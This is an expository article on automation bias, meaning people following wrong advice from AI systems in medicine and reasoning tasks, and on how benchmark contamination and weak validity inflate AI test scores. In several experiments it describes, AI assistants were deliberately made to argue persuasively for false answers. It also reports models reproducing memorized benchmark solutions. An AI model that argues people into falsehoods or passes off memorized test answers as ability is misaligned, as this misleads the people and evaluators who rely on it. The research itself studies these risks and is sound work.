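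Skitka, Mosier and Burdick produced both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to respond. The students knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, students with the computer responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

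Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed such experiments and attributed both errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks can't watch them all closely, so it makes sense to watch least closely whatever a reliable machine already monitors. The longer nothing goes wrong, the better this choice looks and the less the person checks. Some people never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, while others look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

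If attention is the cause, people should depend more on a machine when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half the images they had a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 in their final estimates without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Time pressure didn't make the experts give up right answers more often, but when they did, their new estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without time pressure.

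Attention is probably only part of the explanation. Rosbach and colleagues also cite findings of automation bias in people who had only one task. In those cases, the difficulty of checking the machine's output may matter more.

### When professionals get wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

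| Radiologists | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice from an AI, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But even the best group, whose members had more than 15 years of experience on average, lost almost half its accuracy.

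These figures probably overstate the harm a real system would do. The radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was a simulation, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a working product. A hospital would also probably stop using a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

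Experience protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

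But skilled people also get more answers right on their own, so they have more to lose from wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of computer prompts for detecting cancer. The prompts raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, and cut it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. So a senior doctor isn't necessarily the safest person to pair with a machine, even if routine use doesn't erode the doctor's skills.

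Teaching doctors about AI doesn't fully protect them from following its wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

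The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. Chatbot use was optional, and only about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Considerable harm remained despite the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced that harm.

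The physicians in these experiments received both good and bad advice, and an average score does not show how they responded to each. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the two responses separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a system called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

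When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). These physicians therefore gave 61 wrong answers after refusing good advice and 17 after accepting bad advice.

Citations explained much of why physicians resisted some of CORA's errors and not others. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one citation seemed to support it. They had good reason to pay attention to citations, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and 66% of those where they didn't. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random. Some physicians may have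 found an answer convincing for other reasons and then judged its citations generously.

### Why some studies report very low rates

Two pathology studies from 2026 seem to show that automation bias is a minor problem. Rosbach and colleagues put its rate at 7%. The corresponding figure in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is 0.2%. In that trial, eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI system, four weeks apart, and AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%.

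Both rates are the number of right diagnoses that became wrong after wrong advice, divided by the number of all diagnoses that people made with AI. Most of those diagnoses could not have gone wrong in this way, because the AI was right or the pathologist had already been wrong without it. In the lung trial, the AI's output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong when working alone. That leaves 12 diagnoses that apparently changed from right to wrong because of the AI.

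The pathologists reached the right diagnosis despite the AI in 26 of the 120 readings, and one reading ended in some other error. In 12 others, they gave up a right diagnosis they had made without AI. Even if they had also been right without AI in all 27 of the earlier readings, they would have started with only 39 right diagnoses, so they gave up at least 31% of them. The same trial can support three very different rates.

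| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses given up, among all readings with AI | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Right diagnoses given up, among readings where the pathologist had been right and the AI was wrong | 12 of at most 39 | at least 31% |
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI, among readings where the AI was wrong | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |

The second rate is close to the 35% of right answers that physicians gave up in the dermatology experiment (17 of 48). Dividing those 17 by all 736 decisions would give only 2.3%. The third resembles the measure in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), which looked for automation bias only in cases where the AI gave radiology residents wrong advice. In the lung trial, this measure would exaggerate the AI's influence, because the same cases are often hard for both people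 and machines.

A hospital that wants to know how much damage a system will do needs the first rate. But that rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it would rise if the system were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of patients. The second rate is a better guide to whether doctors would protect those patients. It is also the least certain of the three, because the 120 wrong outputs came from only about 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists.

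The 7% has a different weakness, which is that it may include errors the AI didn't cause. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumor cells as the true value, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. An expert whose estimate was close to 25% might have crossed that threshold on a second look two weeks later, even without AI. By this measure, 38 estimates went from right to wrong with the AI and 29 went from wrong to right, although the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. The rate was also higher than in the lung trial partly because the AI was worse, making substantial errors on about half the images.

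Evidence from across medicine suggests that wrong advice does moderate harm. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

### When is following the machine reasonable?

It can be reasonable to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. A driver who obeys a navigation app that is nearly always right will sometimes end up in a traffic jam, but would probably spend more time in traffic without the app. Whether it is reasonable to follow a machine's advice depends on how often the machine is right, how often the person would be right alone, and how well the person can tell good advice from bad.

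Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on how well people tell right advice from wrong. Participants solved reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In one of the experiments, people followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they could tell the two apart only a little.

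A simple formula shows what such rates imply for a choice between two options. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the rate at which people follow right advice, and *w* the rate at which they follow wrong advice. With two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer must choose the right one, so the accuracy of the person and the AI together is:

team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

A person who is right 92.7% of the time when the AI is right, and 20.2% of the time when it is wrong, will be right about 85% of the time overall if the AI is 90% accurate (0.9 × 0.927 + 0.1 × 0.202). If the AI is 50% accurate, that falls to about 56%. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone therefore gains 15 percentage points with the first AI and loses 14 with the second, while behaving the same way with both. This person gains from any AI that is right more than about 69% of the time.

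By the same formula, people using the 90% system would raise their accuracy from 85% to 90% by copying every answer. They lose 8 points by following wrong advice and another 6.6 by rejecting right advice, and they save only 2 by catching errors. At these rates, using their own judgment beats copying everything only if the AI is right less than about 73% of the time.

Real decisions are more complicated. People probably follow a poor system less than a good one, a person who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one if there are more than two options, and some mistakes are much worse than others. But in the lung trial, trusting the AI too little did cause more errors than trusting it too much. The AI's output was right in 97.7% of readings, while the pathologists who could see it were right in 91.7%. Of the roughly 440 wrong diagnoses they made with AI, about 340 came when the AI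 was right.

None of this makes it reasonable to copy a system whose accuracy one doesn't know. The pathologists in the trial could not have known that the AI would be right in 97.7% of readings, and copying every answer would have made them wrong in the 26 readings where they were right and the AI was wrong. How much following the AI helps depends on its accuracy, *a*, and most users have only a vague idea of *a* for the kind of question they are asking.

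### Why overreliance goes unnoticed

Users of an accurate system have few chances to learn from experience how reliable it is. Suppose two clerks at an insurance company use a system that is right 99% of the time. One checks every recommendation thoroughly, and the other approves them all. They make the same decision in 99 cases out of 100, and the one who doesn't check finishes earlier. A clerk would need to handle about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error, and would then have to recognize it.

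The manager won't see the difference either, because people who rely too much on a good system can still do better than they did before. In the dermatology experiment, 37 of the 46 physicians became more accurate with CORA and only one became less accurate. A physician who changed one right answer to a wrong one and corrected three wrong ones would notice only the overall improvement. Omission errors are even harder to notice, since nothing appears on the screen when the machine misses something.

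People also become more confident when they work with AI. In the lung trial, the pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 on a ten-point scale, and their agreement with each other rose from 0.55 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both increases were partly justified, because accuracy also improved. But eight people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not it is right, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight people who worked separately. A department that treats consensus as proof of quality could become more confident in its mistakes.

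### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

To learn from experience, people need ground-truth feedback, which means finding out the correct answer after a decision from a source other than the adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments how much difference this feedback makes. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say on what day it would be half as big as on day 10. The right answer is day 9, and the tempting one is day 5.

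Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

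In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. In both, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, and the last test was harder for the assistant because it had to talk students out of a right answer they were, on average, 95% confident in.

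| Fifth question | Feedback? | Switched after four right answers from AI | Switched after four wrong answers from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times; the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, students followed the bad assistant much less. They started with high trust and lost it when they learned of its errors. Among students who disagreed with it in the first experiment, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

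Even with feedback, students learned slowly. When there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can do the opposite of what it says. Yet 61% of the unsure students took the bad assistant's advice after seeing it fail four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% of equally unsure students would have changed their answers by chance, and four failures don't prove that a fifth will follow. But the assistant's arguments evidently still persuaded some students after those failures.

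Even the students without feedback suspected some of the assistant's errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also estimated that the bad assistant had made more errors than the good one. They noticed that some of its claims were doubtful but did not conclude that its next claim would be doubtful too. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need someone else to confirm their suspicions before an error lowers their trust in the adviser.

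Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. Among students who were confident in a correct answer, 67% gave it up when the assistant had four confirmed successes, compared with 38% when nobody had confirmed the successes. The students had some reason to trust an adviser with a perfect record, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. But a record measures only how good an adviser is on average and can't show which answer will be wrong. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had likewise seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

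When people were only 50% confident in their own answer, AI was about as good at persuading them of a false answer as of a true one. Among people who were 90% confident, it was about 17 points better at persuading them of the true answer. People who claimed expertise in a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were slightly more resistant.

### Machines compared with human advisers

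People also take bad advice from one another, so following a machine's wrong advice doesn't necessarily mean they believe machines judge better than people. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues therefore included human advisers. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online and had some of them play the assistant. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

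A good record also increased the influence of AI advice more than that of human advice. AI advice persuaded people on the fifth question 90% of the time after four right answers, compared with 55% after two right and two wrong. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't establish that people trust machines more than humans. The advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them, often on a subject they knew little about. Even when they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One defended a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The advisers' messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's, and longer explanations can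 raise people's confidence whether or not the explanations are correct. The result might have been different if the human advisers had known the subject well, as physics teachers would for physics questions.

The label "AI" seems to have mattered little. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", although 94% of the people who talked to AI guessed correctly that it was AI. About half of those who talked to a human also thought it was AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the rest. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which clinicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and did equally badly with both. So at least some apparent faith in machines is deference to advice of any kind.

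A human adviser may serve a few dozen people, but one AI system can advise millions. If the system is wrong about something, they may all get the same bad advice and never learn that it was bad.

### How far the experiments reach

Jones and colleagues studied five short conversations in a single session, and most of their participants were students at one American university with nothing to gain from being right. People who use the same chatbot for a year, on matters they care about, might learn its weaknesses without anyone telling them the answers. Paying people to be right might also help. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them how they had done. This improved results but did not eliminate the tendency to follow wrong advice.

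The assistants also gave wrong answers on purpose and argued for them as persuasively as they could, even though they could have rejected those answers if asked neutrally. A system that is wrong by accident may defend its answer less skillfully. On the other hand, the researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct. Commercial chatbots carry similar warnings, but people soon stop reading them.

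The biggest simplification was probably the feedback. Participants either got the correct answer at once, from a source they had no reason to doubt, or got no feedback. In ordinary life, most people get something in between, such as a friend's objection or an article that contradicts the chatbot. Nobody knows how much of this weaker feedback it takes to change a person's trust in the machine.

### Which decisions come with an answer?

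People have a fair chance of learning when to trust a machine if their work gives them feedback almost as good as the experimenters' feedback. Hurricane forecasters find out within days where a storm went. Programmers can run code written by AI, although code that works today may still contain an error that appears next year. Pathologists sometimes diagnose a frozen slice of tissue during surgery, and a more careful examination of the same tissue later shows whether they were right.

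With other decisions, people get feedback too late or only in part. They may not know for decades whether advice about a pension was good. A radiologist who sends a woman for a biopsy soon learns whether she has cancer, but one who tells her that her mammogram is clear may not learn of a mistake until years later, when she is another doctor's patient. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

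Even a result that comes quickly can be hard to interpret. As Jones and colleagues point out, the outcomes of job applications and business decisions depend on many things besides the advice. Someone who lets a chatbot rewrite a cover letter and doesn't get an interview can't tell whether the letter was bad or another candidate was better. An applicant who does get an interview may credit the chatbot when the real reason was their ten years of experience.

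Some questions never get an answer that everyone accepts. No one can show a voter afterwards that a chatbot's view of a tax policy was mistaken, or tell a woman who left her husband on its advice how the marriage would have gone. People who ask AI about such matters of judgment get no external check on its advice.

Organizations can sometimes create feedback that individuals lack. A single radiologist may see too few errors to learn from, but a hospital could compare every mammogram its radiologists cleared with the cancers that appeared in the next two years, and separately count the cases where the AI was wrong. Software that prompts users to check an answer may help them when they decide, but they can learn afterwards whether they or the machine was right only if someone records what the machine advised, what the person decided and what happened next.

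## How can a test score overstate what an AI system can do?

An organization that keeps no such records has to rely on tests that others have run. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI systems. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems. A program compares the model's final answers with an answer key, and the score is the percentage that match. When a model scores higher than people do, news reports may say that AI is now better than humans at math.

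A test score is only an estimate, because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. A model that gets 80% on 500 questions could easily have scored three or four points higher or lower on another 500 of the same kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% came with error margins or statistical tests. Chance in the selection of questions lowers a score as often as it raises it, but contamination, the presence of test questions or close equivalents in a system's training data, usually raises it.

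### How test questions reach the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the web, where most benchmarks are also available, so test questions can contaminate the training data by accident. An exact copy gets in when a developer's software downloads a page that contains the benchmark. A paraphrase may come from a forum or a set of lecture notes where someone has restated the question. A developer who wants a high place on a leaderboard can also add test questions on purpose.

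The training data can also contain a problem that looks different from the test problem but has the same solution. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises, asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single plain list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a program in one model's training data that did the same job with different names and comments. A model that had learned from this program would know how to do the test task, even though the two share little wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call such equivalents semantic duplicates, and they call training on them soft contamination.

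### Searching one model's training data

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers published theirs. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the much larger first-stage data, about 260 gigabytes altogether. A program converted each passage and test question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each question, the researchers took the 100 closest passages from each of five datasets. A language model then judged whether each passage posed the same task or supplied the idea needed to solve it. A stronger model rechecked the matches, because with up to 500 passages per question, even a few false matches could have distorted the result.

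Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found an equivalent for every MBPP programming task and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the mistake.

The usual filters for removing test questions removed few of the equivalents. These filters mostly check for identical wording, such as a run of 13 matching words. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents. All the filters together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP equivalents.

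The 100% figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. Flattening a list is a standard exercise in programming courses, and nobody would accuse a human programmer of cheating for having done it before. Equivalent problems in the training data are a concern only when people treat the score as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar ones.

To measure how much equivalents raise a score, the researchers trained models with and without them. They used MuSR, a benchmark of stories, such as murder mysteries, that take several steps of reasoning to solve, because their search had found no equivalents of it. They based the rate of contamination on MBPP, where about 40% of the 0.1% of passages closest to a task were equivalents, so roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001) matched any given task. To reproduce that rate, they made four altered versions of each of 125 MuSR stories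 and mixed these 500 with 9,500 ordinary examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then tested all the models on the original 125 stories and 125 others.

| Model | Gain on stories with equivalents in training | Gain on the other stories |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
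| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The gains of 10 to 11 points on the other stories are more worrying, because a search for copies of those stories would have found nothing. But the contamination rate was realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP, whose easy exercises are common on the web. The result shows what could happen to a reasoning test if its questions were equally common. The models are also small, and part of Olmo 3's gain came about because the version trained on ordinary examples got worse late in training, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% on the other stories.

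### Does practice on one test help with another?

If a model improves on stories it has never seen because it has become better at reasoning, it should also improve on other tests of the same skill. In a separate experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 only on MuSR stories or equivalents of them, with worked solutions by a stronger model. Its accuracy on MuSR rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, whether or not the training had included a version of the story being tested. On TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, its accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%. The researchers use the term "shallow generalization" for an improvement limited to one benchmark.

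A likely explanation is that questions in the same benchmark resemble each other in ways that have little to do with the skill being tested. If the stories follow a common plan, a model can learn where the decisive clue usually appears. A student who practises on ten years of one examiner's papers will likewise do better on that examiner's next paper, but perhaps no better on anyone else's. Familiarity with the topic isn't enough to explain the gain, because training on the most similar passages that were not equivalents hardly changed the MuSR score.

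The evidence that the gains don't carry over to other tests is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Guessing would score about 24% on TrueDetective, so the test was probably too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. The ZebraLogic puzzles were compared with science questions, which test a different skill. The best comparison was HumanEval, a programming benchmark like MBPP. Training on equivalents of MBPP tasks raised the model's HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The model therefore seems to have learned something useful outside the test, at least for programming. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against reading their work as a debunking of AI, since they think the benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory.

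### Rankings and comparisons with people

If most developers train on the same web data, contamination may raise all their models' scores by similar amounts. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether it changes how models rank. They compared 47 models' answers to 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, each in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that had memorized the original questions rather than learned the subject should do worse on the paraphrases. The models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.997 (1 means the same order), and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

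The method could detect contamination that differed between models. Xiao and Cheng also had answers from models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these models fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when the paraphrases replaced the original questions.

Xiao and Cheng compared each model's drop in score on paraphrased questions with a typical drop. They did this because a paraphrase can be harder than the original even for a model that has seen neither. On one benchmark, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The comparison cancels out any inflation that all the models share, so, despite the paper's title, Xiao and Cheng did not measure that shared inflation. Their figure for it, from a few points to twenty, comes from earlier work. Soft contamination could also raise a model's score on both versions of a question, because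 the paraphrase is equivalent to the original.

The 47 models, which include Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, were released before models that reason at length became common. They also differed greatly in size and ability, so a few points of inflation could not have changed their ranking much. Small differences in contamination matter more when two leading models score a point apart.

Even if contamination doesn't change how models rank against each other, it can reverse a comparison with people, because it raises only the models' scores. Suppose two models score 92 and 90 on a test where people score 87, and contamination has added 8 points to each model's score. Without contamination, the models would score 84 and 82, both below people.

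| | Reported score | Score without contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 84 |
| Model B | 90 | 82 |
| People | 87 | 87 |

Model A is still two points ahead of model B, but both are now behind people. A model falls behind people when the shared inflation is larger than its lead over them, which is 5 points for model A and 3 for model B. A company could rightly choose A over B from these scores and still be wrong to replace its staff with either.

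Human scores may need correcting too. Law graduates prepare for the bar exam with past papers, so their scores may also include some shallow learning, and removing it only from the machine's score would be unfair. The comparison also depends on how researchers obtain the human score. A model that outscores people by 30 points would still be ahead under any of the estimates above.

It is unknown how much contamination inflates current models' scores. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) argue in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* that removing contaminated questions would substantially narrow the gap between models and experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. But they calculated this effect with a formula, multiplying accuracy by the share of questions they found online and by 0.4. When they tested six models on paraphrases of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 5 points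 on average, but GPT-4o's rose by 9. These results are too small and mixed to use for correcting any model's score.

Faulty questions can also make a score too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 real software problems, in which a model writes a fix and hidden tests check it. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test, for example, required a function name that did not appear in the problem description. These faults made about 82 of the 500 problems very hard or impossible to solve from the description alone, so an excellent programmer might score no more than about 84%.

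GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one case, its written reasoning included details of the required change that came from the software's release notes. Faults in the test lowered scores and memorized solutions raised them, so no one could tell from a score alone whether it overstated or understated the model's ability.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

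Even an uncontaminated score can mislead people about what a system can do. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the public cares less about a score on a math benchmark than about whether the system can do the math in a tax return. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math, but are less sure of its validity when people use it to test logical reasoning.

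Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53% came with some evidence that they measure what they claim to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Almost half of those that defined the ability they tested used a contested definition. Small details of a test can also limit what a score shows. The AIME, a math competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it doesn't show that a model can handle more difficult numbers.

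One way to check validity is to compare how different tests rank the same models. Two tests of reasoning should agree more closely with each other than with a test of knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of reasoning often agreed as closely with tests of knowledge as with each other. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade the answers also tended to produce similar rankings, even when they were supposed to measure different things.

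The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, but it can measure reasoning instead. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy scores on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A company that reported a better score might therefore have improved its model's reasoning without reducing the model's bias.

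These results don't prove that most benchmarks are invalid. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may affect performance on many tests, in which case good tests of reasoning and knowledge would rank models similarly. But a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark would then be evidence of a model's general ability and little evidence of its reasoning in particular.

Judgment is especially hard to test with an answer key, because it deals with questions that have no settled answer. About 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match. A test could include a question about whether a baker will repay a loan, but the test's developers would have to use old loans or wait several years for the answer.

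An employer can infer more from a person's exam score than from a model's. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has usually also spent years with patients, so the score is also a sign of skills the exam didn't test. A model can get the same score without those skills, and a hospital that interprets the two scores the same way will expect too much of the model.

### Why contamination is hard to detect

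Outsiders can't search secret training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems in SWE-bench Verified. All three could recall details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model reproduced part of one solution when given only the problem's identification number. Recall like this is strong evidence that a problem was in the model's training data, but a model that recalls nothing may still have learned from equivalent problems.

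Other methods rely on the fact that models tend to be more confident about text they have seen. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. Some worked at first, but all became less accurate after brief further training, even though much of the score inflation remained. When the researchers contaminated models that could already reason at length, most methods did little better than guessing.

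The contaminated models had also become more confident about similar questions they had not seen, so the methods could no longer clearly distinguish these from the questions they had seen. This fits the finding that training on equivalents of some MuSR stories raised scores on the others. A developer could inflate a score, deliberately or by accident, and outside checkers might not detect it.

### New questions and new proofs

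The obvious remedy is to ask questions that the model cannot have seen, either by keeping some secret or by replacing them regularly. Bean and colleagues recommend a secret set for GSM8K, and cite work in which models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) recommend that test authors protect their questions but publish their procedures, so that outsiders can check how a test works without seeing the questions. They also expect good questions to become more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts will be able to write hard enough ones.

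Secret questions reduce contamination but don't eliminate it. The training data may already contain an equivalent, and a model trained on the published questions may do better on secret ones written to the same plan. A new test can also be flawed. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model with a score of 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

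Some critics conclude that benchmarks provide almost no evidence of general ability. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) attribute good scores to training data that contains much of the test, and argue that such contamination can rarely be ruled out. They have a fair point about the difficulty of ruling it out, but contamination cannot explain a solution to a problem that nobody had solved before.

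On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because mathematicians had failed to find one. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks that each step follows from the ones before it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. An OpenAI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier is similar evidence.

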